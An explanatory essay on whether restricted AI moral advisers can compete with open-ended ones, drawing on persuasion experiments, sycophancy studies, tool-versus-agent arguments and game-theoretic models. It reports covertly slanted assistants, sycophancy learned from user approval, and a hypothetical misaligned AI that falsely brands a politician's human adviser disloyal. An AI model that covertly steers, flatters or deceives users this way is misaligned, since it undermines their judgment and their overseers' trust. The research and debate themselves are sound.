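# Can restricted AI advisers survive competition from unrestricted ones?

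## What is a restricted AI adviser, and why would anyone want one?

An AI adviser is an AI system that people consult for guidance. It is restricted if its makers, users or regulators deliberately limit what it may output. A restricted adviser might supply only facts and calculations, ask only questions, or give only short answers that someone can check. An open-ended adviser may argue, recommend, reassure and converse freely about anything the user raises. Today's general-purpose chatbots are close to open-ended.

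The case for restricting AI advisers mostly concerns moral reflection, which means working out, alone or with others, what is right or valuable, and possibly changing one's mind. Some writers on AI safety fear that a highly capable adviser could steer people, which means moving their conclusions, intentionally or not, by means that do not depend on whether those conclusions are right. An adviser that is allowed to say less has fewer ways to steer people, but it also helps them less. A person who tires of it can switch to an unrestricted one, and so can a company or government that fears falling behind. Nobody has yet run a restricted adviser for the moral reflection of a whole society, so the evidence about the danger, and about whether the safeguard could last, comes from related cases.

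### The long reflection

The most ambitious setting for such an adviser is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out its values before making irreversible decisions such as whether to settle other star systems. In the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in *What is existential security*, humanity first reaches existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (existential risk being the risk of extinction or permanent ruin). It then reflects, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists proposed lengths from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years.

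The million-year figure comes from the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he argued that finding out what society wants is no substitute for finding out what is right, since a few hundred years ago "society" would have meant white men. Even a very long delay would sacrifice little, he argued, because Earth has half a billion years or more left. He thought it would be reckless to tell advanced AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, because that would close off options. He preferred to have them do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while humans keep the judgment of right and wrong or hand it over only gradually. MacAskill thought it very unlikely that history would go this way.

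According to the EA Forum entry, some critics of the idea doubt that humanity could bring existential risk close to zero without first settling questions about space colonisation, global governance and cognitive enhancement, which were supposed to stay open. Others dispute the human veto. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested, and for building AIs that change their priorities in response to moral argument. If that is right, restricting an AI adviser silences the better reasoner. Stefan Torges, in a November 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, is closer to MacAskill in favouring patience. He writes that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming".

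### How an adviser could steer

Under MacAskill's division of labour, humans draw their own conclusions from arguments that AIs supply. This protects human judgment only if people can evaluate the arguments well. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, doubts that they can.

Dai starts from a known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on pictures unlike any in its training data, or on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People formed their moral judgments under particular conditions, and outside those conditions their judgments may be close to random. An AI that sincerely tries to help could push people outside those conditions by giving them power faster than their moral understanding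 grows, or by offering options that some part of human motivation cannot resist. It could also, at the user's request, produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. This last possibility is the one that bears on advisers, because a system that searches a vast number of arguments for those a user finds convincing is also, in effect, searching for the flaws in that user's judgment.

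Success is also easier to measure when training an AI to manipulate people deliberately than when training one to defend against manipulation. Someone training a manipulator can check whether the target now holds the desired view. There is no such measure for defense, because nobody knows how to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion.

One reply to Dai is that people can also reason explicitly, which has served them well in environments very unlike those in which they evolved, so explicit reasoning may catch bad arguments that intuition lets through. Dai grants that the two check each other but points out that both can err in the same direction, and that Nazism and cults won people over despite both, without any AI. A more awkward objection is that if a person's values are themselves the standard, it is unclear how an argument could corrupt them rather than merely change them. Someone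 who believes in moral truths can answer that the argument moved the person away from the truth. Anyone else has to say something weaker, perhaps that the person would disown the change after thinking longer and knowing more.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluator METR, argued that commercial developers could build manipulative systems without intending to. If they train on naive customer feedback, rewarding whatever users like, they will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear, reinforce what they already believe and lock in their misconceptions. This is usually called sycophancy. Developers can collect huge amounts of approval within minutes, but they get evidence that a user has come to understand something better much later, if ever.

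Barnes also described how misplaced trust could build up. An assistant gives correct and useful answers about daily life, where the user can check them. The user then starts to prefer it to friends on questions whose answers they can't check, and lets it filter the news. Moral questions are among the hardest to check. Barnes feared that society could split into isolated ideological groups, each hearing only what suits it, and lose its capacity for collective moral reflection.

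Dai's adviser leads people to conclusions they should not have reached, while Barnes's makes them more confident in what they already believed. An experiment that measures how far opinions move would detect the first effect but miss the second. Barnes estimated that the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the one from more standard failures of AI alignment, because evolution should have left people hard for strangers to manipulate and political campaigns had shown small effects. But campaigns never had much time with each voter, and an AI companion or assistant would have plenty.

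### Kinds of restriction

Barnes's remedies included training systems to be truthful and not tuning them on naive feedback. Restriction is cruder, and part of its appeal is that crude rules are easier to apply. A rule against manipulation is hard to apply if nobody can tell manipulation from useful discussion. It would still be easy to apply a rule against recommendations or against replies of more than fifty words.

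The question of how much a society should sacrifice for people not yet born is partly arithmetic and partly moral. Economists often give a future benefit less weight the longer it is delayed. At a yearly discount rate of $r$, a benefit $B$ that arrives in $t$ years counts today as $B/(1+r)^t$. Whether being born later should count against anyone at all is plainly a moral question. The table gives invented answers to the question of how much to sacrifice, ordered roughly from the adviser allowed to assert the most to the one allowed to assert the least.

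| Adviser | What it may output | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Anything | A long case that future people matter as much as living ones, a reply to the user's worry about present poverty, a proposal to set aside 2% of national income, and reassurance that this is a reasonable view |
| Short answers | A few sentences, including a verdict | About 2% of national income: future people matter equally but will probably be richer |
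| No recommendations | Arguments on all sides, without a verdict | The case for equal weight, the case for putting the living first, and the reasons each side gives against the other |
| Checkable output | Only what the user or a third party can verify without trusting the adviser | The user said that birth dates are morally irrelevant and also that welfare should count for less merely because it comes later; these two statements conflict |
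| Facts and calculations | Empirical and numerical statements only | 100 units of benefit a century from now count as 37 today at a discount rate of 1%, and as 5 at a rate of 3% |
| Questions only | No assertions | Would you accept the same policy if you were going to be born a hundred years from now? |

The rows are only loosely ordered, and a designer could combine several. Checkable output is not the same as factual output. A true statistic from a source that no one else can inspect is a fact, but it is not checkable. A contradiction between two of the user's moral principles is checkable, even though neither principle is a fact. Existing proposals fall at various points on the scale and beyond its end. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) mentions artificial moral advisers that would correct a user's biases, others that would conduct a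 Socratic dialogue, and one that would take over moral decisions completely.

Every row of the table leaves the adviser some way to steer the user. A calculator that shows only the 3% line can influence a user much as a recommendation would, even if every figure is correct. The question about being born later encourages one answer over another. A user can check each step of an argument, but not why the adviser chose those steps out of thousands. A restriction can reduce the number of ways to steer, so it helps to know which ones influence users most.

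### How far AI advice moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in live text chats, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main tests, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had paid preparation time and cash bonuses, and they shifted agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of humans.

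One follow-up comes close to testing a restricted AI. Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at a human pace, where before it had written nearly 300 words almost instantly. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points but remained more than two thirds of its original size. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as the best-coached humans in the study, debaters who had by then practised against the AI that beat them.

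The reason for the drop matters more than its size when choosing a restriction. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across conditions the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had made things up. This is steering in the strict sense, because the influence did not depend on the claims being true. Making many factual claims was the most effective persuasion method these experiments identified, and a facts-only rule still allows it unless someone also limits the number of claims and checks their content.

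The effects did fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. In a separate experiment, AI raised much more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation seems to do little lasting damage to reflection, but people who keep an adviser talk to it repeatedly.

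Those participants had signed up to be argued with, and the AI had been instructed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 American voters had four weeks to get used to a custom-built assistant. For the next eight weeks, some of the assistants quietly argued against their user's view of universal basic income, but only when the subject could come up naturally. Views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the policy question. Among users whose assistant had been neutral, one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

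This weakens the case for restricting everyday assistants. The slanted assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four users in ten never met the subject at all. Those who met it more often did not move further. Users also noticed: they rated the slanted assistant as more biased and were less inclined to go on using it, which suggests that competition punishes some steering without any rule. (It would not punish the flattering kind that Barnes described, because users like it.)

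Users of an adviser for moral reflection, however, bring the moral question themselves and stay on it, so the adviser does not have to wait for an opening. A side test by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, and gave some of them a version with covert instructions to present social media favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. The comparison is still rough, because social media is not a question of ultimate value and people may hold their moral views more firmly than their views on apps.

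People may also change a rating without changing what they do. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had a representative British sample of 2,302 people talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. That figure is often quoted without the comparison to the hobby group, where 59.5% said they had followed what the chatbot suggested. The difference is about 16 points, and both figures are self-reported.

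Designers should worry more that people followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice, at a rate above 60%. But the advice was mostly sound, and following sensible advice is not a failure of judgment. Luettgau and colleagues judged 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and their filter stopped those from reaching anyone. Sycophancy overall did not predict who followed the advice, although a later exploratory analysis linked flattery in particular to higher rates of following it. The advice did participants no lasting good compared with talking about hobbies, so they might lose less from having a restricted adviser than its critics suppose, at least in well-being.

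Only Landes and colleagues tested moral advice directly. Their dilemmas were small, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 or to a stranger for $300. In a study of 189 people, those who read advice favouring the selfish option gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the opposite advice. It made no difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. In another study, of 490 people, some first tried out an incompetent adviser, which responded to a question about idle teammates by suggesting daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. Its later moral advice influenced them as much as advice from a competent version influenced others.

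The last study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the selfish recommendation. Some participants saw good reasons, some saw only a restatement of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The recommendation with only a restatement moved answers about 7 points toward the recommendation, and good reasons had no detectable additional effect. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong.

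That result suggests removing the recommendation itself, and it counts against an adviser that keeps its answers short but may still give a verdict. It can be reconciled with the finding that persuasion grows with the number of claims, because the tasks were so different. One involved four sentences about a laptop, and the other a long argument over policy. Neither group of participants weighed the quality of the reasons very carefully. A designer guided by both results would limit both recommendations and the number of claims, since a rule against one would not restrict the other.

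But the moral effects were modest. Even after selfish advice, the average answer in the final study stayed on the generous side of the scale, and participants rejected nonsense. The study used only two everyday dilemmas and only selfish advice. We don't know whether people would defer in the same way about what they owe to future generations, after months of thought and with other people arguing back. We also don't know whether they would accept a bare number from a facts-only adviser because it, too, seemed good enough.

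### Three senses of survival

Whether a restricted adviser survives competition depends on what counts as surviving. It survives in *existence* if someone still runs it and people who want it can get it. A few devotees and a small grant would be enough for that. It survives in *use* if a large part of the population consults it regularly. It survives in *reliance* if it is what people depend on when they form moral conclusions.

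An adviser can exist and be widely used without people relying on it for their decisions. A facts-only adviser could be on every school laptop, yet pupils might use it only for homework and ask a chatbot that gives opinions what they owe their grandchildren. Usage logs can be used to establish that an adviser exists and is used. Reliance is much harder to observe, since a person may consult both kinds of adviser and not know which one influenced their decision. Someone who gets figures from the restricted adviser and then asks an unrestricted one what to make of them is getting the recommendation from the unrestricted one, and the recommendation is what moved people in the laptop dilemma.

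But reliance is the sense of survival that matters for the dangers Dai and Barnes describe. It can fail even when nobody gives up the restricted adviser, because friends, teachers and politicians pass on arguments they picked up from open-ended advisers. Dai considered the extreme defence of cutting off all outside contact, including with other people, because any of them might be a mouthpiece for someone else's AI. But Dai noted that this isolation would greatly harm a person's moral development.

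## What does a restricted adviser cost those who use it?

A user who keeps a restricted adviser gives up what an unrestricted one would have added, such as a recommendation, reassurance, or an argument the user might have needed weeks to find alone. Ordinary caution could keep users loyal if they lose little this way, but they will need a stronger reason to stay if they lose a lot or if rivals gain from their loss. Nobody has measured how much users lose when they rely on a restricted adviser for moral reflection. The closest debate is an older one about whether an AI that only informs people can compete with one that acts for them.

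### Informing and acting

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps. A tool AI works out which action would best serve a given aim and displays the answer, while an agent AI also takes the action itself. With a tool, a person decides whether to act on the answer, so in theory the AI can't do anything that people have not approved.

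The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that tools would lose to agents, both as products and as thinkers. The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

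Suppose an AI and its human supervisor each account for half the time a decision takes. Making the AI ten times faster cuts the total time to 55% of what it was, and the human then accounts for 91% of it. Even an infinitely fast AI would only halve the original time. Each improvement in the AI therefore increases the share of time that firms could save by removing the human.

Humans can also make the result worse. In advanced chess, where people team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other side made mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and the human role shrank to preparing openings. People who stop doing a task also lose the skill to check it. And customers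 usually want a result more than advice about it, as when a driver uses a map app to get somewhere.

It is less obvious that agents will also be better thinkers. Gwern argues that they will be, because a system learns more from the same resources if it can choose which examples to study, how long to spend on a hard case, what to look up and which experiment to try. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games, and superhuman strength only after playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can match any tool, since an agent that only communicates is a tool, and can do better where acting helps. He notes that this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act.

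An open-ended adviser that argues, consoles and recommends but never acts is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, so none of this applies automatically to a choice between two advisers. The short proof applies best, because an open-ended adviser can confine itself to facts or questions whenever those serve the user, and so ought to be at least as helpful as an adviser that can do nothing else. But the proof's condition about knowing when not to act is much harder to meet here than in Go, where a program finds out from the result that it played badly. An adviser gets no such signal when it should have left a moral question open, and if it learns from users' approval, as Barnes feared, it will learn to give them the answers they like. The proof also leaves out the value of being unable to make recommendations. A person who wants to reach a conclusion unaided may trust an adviser with that limit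 more than one that can recommend but usually chooses not to.

Speed matters for decisions with a deadline. An adviser that supplies only figures leaves the user to weigh them, and as the figures arrive faster, the weighing takes up more of the total time. A company choosing a supplier would mind that. But moral reflection consists of the weighing, so a user who lets an AI do it gets a verdict sooner but has not reflected. MacAskill, who thought that humanity could take a million years to reflect, would hardly mind the delay. Chess is also a poor guide to moral reflection, because a human-computer chess team can learn from its results that the human is the weak partner. No results could show that in a discussion of what people owe their descendants, even if Bentham's Bulldog is right that AIs would reason about it better.

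Customers' preferences are harder to judge. Some people who ask a moral question want to understand it, but those who want someone to settle it for them will find a questions-only adviser close to useless.

Gwern's claim about learning hardly carries over at all, because a limit on what an adviser may output is not a limit on how it learns or works. A facts-only adviser could search databases, run simulations and spend an hour on a hard question before printing a single number. (It does lose something if it may not ask the user anything, since it then has to guess which number the user needs.)

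### The same intelligence behind both

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests that tools and agents specialise rather than compete. A forklift has strength but no plans, and an ordinary person driving one can outlift a champion strength athlete. Similarly, a language model that predicts text could have intelligence without aims, and people or AI agents with their own aims could use it. At the time, developers spent the vast majority of their computing power on the predictor and comparatively little on turning it into a chatbot or an agent. On this view, the predictor supplies most of the intelligence for many different agents, so someone who wants a better agent has a reason to build a better predictor.

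Barak's description of training is out of date. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that developers relied mainly on text prediction from 2018 to 2023 and then began to add large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. This supports Gwern's prediction that learning by acting would become essential. But prediction training still matters. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor built a coding agent on Kimi K2.5, another developer's open model. Cursor first trained the model further on prediction, with an emphasis on code, and the improvement led to a better agent after large-scale reinforcement learning.

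Two advisers could share a base model in the same way, one with restricted output and one with unrestricted output. The restricted adviser would then be just as intelligent, and its users would lose only the output it withholds. Anyone with access to the base model could also easily undo the restriction by building an open-ended adviser on it.

How much users give up depends on the restriction. One restriction is to require output that can be checked. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. It solved 60% of a set of grade-school math problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. They called the difference the legibility tax.

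Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, almost eliminated this tax by splitting the work between two models, a solver and a translator. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solver's reasoning so that a checker can follow it, while keeping the solver's answer. During training, the translator also practises making a convincing case for wrong answers, and the checker learns to reject these and accept correct solutions. The solver alone got 57.0% of the test problems right, compared with 56.9% after translation. A single model trained to be both correct and easy to check got 22.3%.

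The models were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people could follow the translated solutions. The method also needs an answer key, because the checker learns from solutions marked right or wrong. There is no agreed key for what people owe to future generations. An adviser that looks for contradictions among a user's principles, or that shows its working in a calculation, might still lose hardly any accuracy. Its users would lose more from the questions it has to leave alone, and a translator cannot help with those. For example, it could tell them that two of their views about future people conflict, but not which one to give up.

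### Distrust as a handicap

The disadvantages discussed so far affect only the user. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (Rushing, 2026), an essay on an online forum, adds that the restriction may benefit the user's rivals. Rushing imagines a busy politician whose trust in an AI has grown much as Barnes described. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI later suggests, falsely, that a longtime human adviser is disloyal, it does not need to be eloquent. The politician's staff also consult the AI.

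The politician could insist on checking everything, but that takes time. Rushing predicts that people who distrust very capable AIs will be slower than people who trust them and will lose out to them, much as companies slow down when they put more constraints on their employees. A restricted adviser turns distrust into a rule, so it would slow its users in the same way.

This is a conjecture without data, and it concerns AIs far more capable than those in most persuasion experiments. Rushing has in mind systems that outperform humans at every kind of remote work and speed up AI research a hundredfold. The AI in the story is also working against its users, so the people who get ahead by trusting it are the people it deceives. Distrust is therefore a handicap only until the deception does its damage, but a cautious government could lose its position to a trusting one long before anyone found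 out which was right.

Governments have always had advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field, and democracies have survived them. But *Rushing* argues that misguided human advisers found it hard to influence many decision-makers at once, and that the person in charge still did nearly all the important thinking. Neither would be true of an AI that a whole government consults. A facts-only rule would leave the thinking to the politician, though a single system might still select the facts for everyone in the government.

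The handicap also depends on whether the adviser's users are competing with anyone. A legislature that takes an extra year to decide what it owes to people not yet born loses nothing to a neighbour that decides faster, unless the decision affects something they compete over, such as trade or weapons.

### The price for a whole economy

An estimate of what restriction could cost in such a contest comes from the research organisation RAND. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares two imagined economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems also work and do research on their own, and firms can add more of them by buying computing power. Output $Y$ depends on capital $K$, technology $A$ and labour:

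$$Y_{\text{Tool}} = K^{\alpha}\,(A\,L_H)^{1-\alpha}$$

$$Y_{\text{Agent}} = K^{\alpha}\,\big(A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\big)^{1-\alpha}$$

$L_H$ is the number of human workers, $L_{AI}$ is the number of AI agents, and $\omega$ is the number of human workers that one agent is worth. The exponent $\alpha$, set at 0.35, is capital's share of output. The workforce grows only as fast as the human population in Tool World, but in Agent World it can grow as fast as people build computers, and AI researchers also speed up the growth of $A$.

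Many of the inputs are guesses (for $\omega$, anything from 1 to 10), so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations. On average, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%, a gap of 3.8 percentage points, though the median gap was 2.6. By 2045 Agent World's GDP was on average about 3.6 times larger than Tool World's. In about 2% of runs Tool World came out slightly ahead, because agents were few and not very efficient.

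A few runs in which output exploded pull up the 3.6 figure. If each economy instead grew at its median rate, 4.6% in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, Agent World would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World after twenty years. Sytsma acknowledges that the direction of the result is unsurprising, because Tool World by definition has a bottleneck that Agent World lacks.

Sytsma also assumes that Agent World is safe, with agents that reliably do what people want and a transition without unrest. The gap is therefore what people would forgo by choosing Tool World when agents would have been safe anyway. Sytsma then calculated how large the benefits missing from the model, such as safety, would have to be to make Tool World the better choice. Through 2045, they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on the planner's attitude to risk, or between 2.4 and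 7.7 times if the growth gap persisted afterwards. Sytsma calls the threshold through 2045 relatively modest, given that the danger may include human extinction.

None of these figures measures what people lose by using a restricted moral adviser. Tool World excludes AI workers, but its inhabitants could still consult an adviser that argues and recommends without restriction. A country could also run its factories and laboratories with millions of AI agents while its citizens used a restricted adviser for moral questions. That restriction would not change $L_{AI}$, though people would lose some time and perhaps some good ideas. If, for illustration, every worker lost one hour of a 40-hour week to questions that an open-ended adviser would have settled at once, output would be about 2.5% lower. Tool World's output, by contrast, typically falls further behind every year.

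The cost would be much higher if economic decisions had to wait until moral reflection was finished. Whether to let AI agents copy themselves without limit is partly a moral question, and in Sytsma's model, a society that reaches unlimited copying one year earlier gains the equivalent of about 60% of a year's GDP. Delaying that decision by a year to reflect would cost about as much, which is one reason some writers want to keep moral reflection separate from economic and military competition.

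### When the restriction is worth keeping

A small model helps to weigh these costs against the danger of steering. The numbers are arbitrary and serve only as an illustration. An open-ended adviser is worth 10 to its user and a restricted one 7. Bad steering, which leaves the user with a conclusion that the user should not have reached, costs 20, and an open-ended adviser causes it with probability $p$. Suppose for now that the restricted adviser never does. The open-ended adviser is then worth $10 - 20p$ on average, and the restricted one is the better choice when

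$$20p > 3, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.15.$$

A user who believes that $p$ is 0.05 expects 9 from the open-ended adviser and leaves the restricted one. If $p$ is really 0.2, that user gets 6 on average and would have done better to stay. The user may never learn of the mistake from experience, because someone who has been successfully steered by an adviser will probably feel better informed. Conversely, a user who believes that $p$ is 0.2 when it is really 0.05 stays with the restricted adviser and gets 2 less on average.

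Real restrictions leave some steering in place, as the word limit did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If a restriction only lowers the probability of bad steering from $p$ to $q$, the user is better off with the restricted adviser when $20(p-q) > 3$. Halving the risk from 0.2 to 0.1 is not enough, because the user then gets $7 - 2 = 5$ from the restricted adviser and 6 from the open-ended one. With $p$ at 0.2, the restriction has to bring the risk below 0.05 for the user to benefit.

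Better information will not always keep people with a restricted adviser either, because some of the harm from their mistakes may fall on others. If an adviser talks someone into neglecting future generations, that person suffers almost none of the harm. Suppose half of the damage falls on others. A selfish user who knows that $p$ is 0.2 then counts a loss of 2 instead of 4, values the open-ended adviser at 8, and leaves the restricted one.

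### Two rivals

Suppose two rivals, which might be companies or states, both know that $p$ is 0.2. If both use restricted advisers, each gets 7. If both use open-ended ones, each gets 6, since $10 - 20 \times 0.2 = 6$. If only one side uses a restricted adviser, that side falls behind and loses 2, leaving it with 5. The other side gains an advantage, which is 0.5 in one version of the table and 2 in the other. Each entry is what a side gets, given its own choice and its rival's.

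| Own adviser | Rival's adviser | Small advantage | Large advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Restricted | 7 | 7 |
| Open-ended | Restricted | 6.5 | 8 |
| Restricted | Open-ended | 5 | 5 |
| Open-ended | Open-ended | 6 | 6 |

With the small advantage, the rivals are in an assurance game, in which each side wants to keep the restriction as long as it expects the other to do the same. Dropping it against a restricted rival brings 6.5 instead of 7, so neither side has a motive to go first. But a side that expects its rival to drop the restriction should drop it too, since 6 is better than 5. It is therefore stable for both to keep the restriction or for both to drop it, and they will both keep it only if they trust each other enough. If a side thinks its rival will keep the restriction with probability $t$, it expects $5 + 2t$ from keeping its own and $6 + 0.5t$ from dropping it, so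 it should keep the restriction when $t$ is above two thirds. Open inspections or a good record could provide that much confidence without punishment.

With the large advantage, the same rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting to an open-ended adviser brings 8 instead of 7 against a restricted rival and 6 instead of 5 against an open-ended one, a gain of 1 either way. Each side therefore has just as strong a reason to defect even if it is certain the other won't, and both end up with 6 when they could have had 7. A penalty greater than 1 for using an open-ended adviser would remove the incentive. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed 4.

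Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes penalize defection themselves. Suppose each side threatens to abandon its own restriction for good if the other defects. A defector then gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later one, so defection brings no expected net gain if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. The threat does not deter defection if neither side can see which adviser the other uses, or if the first defector gains a lead large enough to end the contest.

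The rivals face a prisoner's dilemma if the lone defector's advantage is greater than 1, the amount each side loses when both abandon the restriction. Gwern and Rushing both describe large advantages for whoever lets a capable AI do more, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. But they are writing about trading firms, armies and governments in a hurry. If moral reflection has no effect on a side's competitive position, a restricted adviser is worth 7 and an open-ended one 6 whatever the rival does, and each side can keep its restriction without trust or enforcement. In real disputes, states or AI companies usually also disagree about how large the advantage is.

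The danger of steering also matters. If $p$ were above 0.25, a side would do better to keep its restriction in either version of the game, even against a rival that had dropped its own. Below 0.15, both would be better off with open-ended advisers. The rivals need trust or enforcement only if $p$ is between 0.15 and 0.25 and they agree about its value. If one side wrongly believes that $p$ is 0.05, it sees nothing worth protecting and takes the open-ended adviser, whatever assurances it receives. The other side knows that $p$ is 0.2 but gives up its restriction too, because against an open-ended rival it gets 6 without the restriction and 5 with it.

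## Do people keep a restricted adviser when an open-ended one is a click away?

Early in 2026, 500 American adults each discussed a personal situation they wanted advice on with three unlabelled chatbots. One supported whatever view they held, one impartially laid out several perspectives, and one questioned their reasoning and offered counterarguments. After three turns with each, participants picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54.6% picked the one that supported their view, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%.

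People who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best. They were more likely than those who picked the challenging chatbot to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

This differs from what people say they want from an AI. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 228 people rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them, coming either from someone close or from an AI. They wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from people, but practical advice about equally from both. A designer who relied on that survey would build a dry, informative adviser, but more than half the users in the choice experiment preferred something else.

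In a longer study of 1,364 people, participants could not choose their adviser. Each person in the AI groups was assigned one chatbot for twelve conversations over three weeks, about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. About 84% completed all twelve, and dropout did not differ detectably between the three chatbot styles. So people will keep using even an argumentative adviser if they are paid to and have no alternative.

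But users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than users of the neutral one, and the gap widened over the following weeks. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. In a content analysis, its advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user, which is a more serious fault in a moral adviser than in most other advisers.

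### How much agreement people want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) got what looks like the opposite result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of thirty, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, and in others with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Of the considerations the chatbots raised, 62% supported the user's leaning with the ordinary chatbot and 77% with the more sycophantic one.

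After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyment on five-point scales and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one in a later task. The researchers acted on one of those requests for a random 1% of people, so the answer had some consequence. Extra sycophancy lowered usefulness ratings by 0.07 points, enjoyment ratings by 0.03 points, and the share who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, from roughly 65%. These effects are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, so they are weaker evidence that people dislike extra flattery than that they don't want more of it.

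Both results can be true, because the two experiments compared different things. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with two that affirmed users less than ordinary chatbots do. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one that affirmed users more. Suppose that people like an adviser less the further its level of agreement $s$ is from some preferred level $s^*$:

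$$u(s) = -(s - s^*)^2$$

Let $s$ be the share of an adviser's considerations that favour the user's side, and suppose that a neutral chatbot scores 0.50, an ordinary one 0.62 and a very sycophantic one 0.77. People then pick whichever adviser is closer to $s^*$. They prefer 0.77 to 0.50 if $s^*$ is above the midpoint, 0.635, and they prefer 0.62 to 0.77 if $s^*$ is below 0.695. Any preferred level between those two values produces both findings. (The numbers are only illustrative, since Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure their chatbots on this scale.)

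Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point", the level of favouring their side that users like. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favoured the user's side on average, with no upward trend since 2024. This could be because companies found the level users like and stopped there, but companies that train their models in similar ways might also have reached similar levels by accident.

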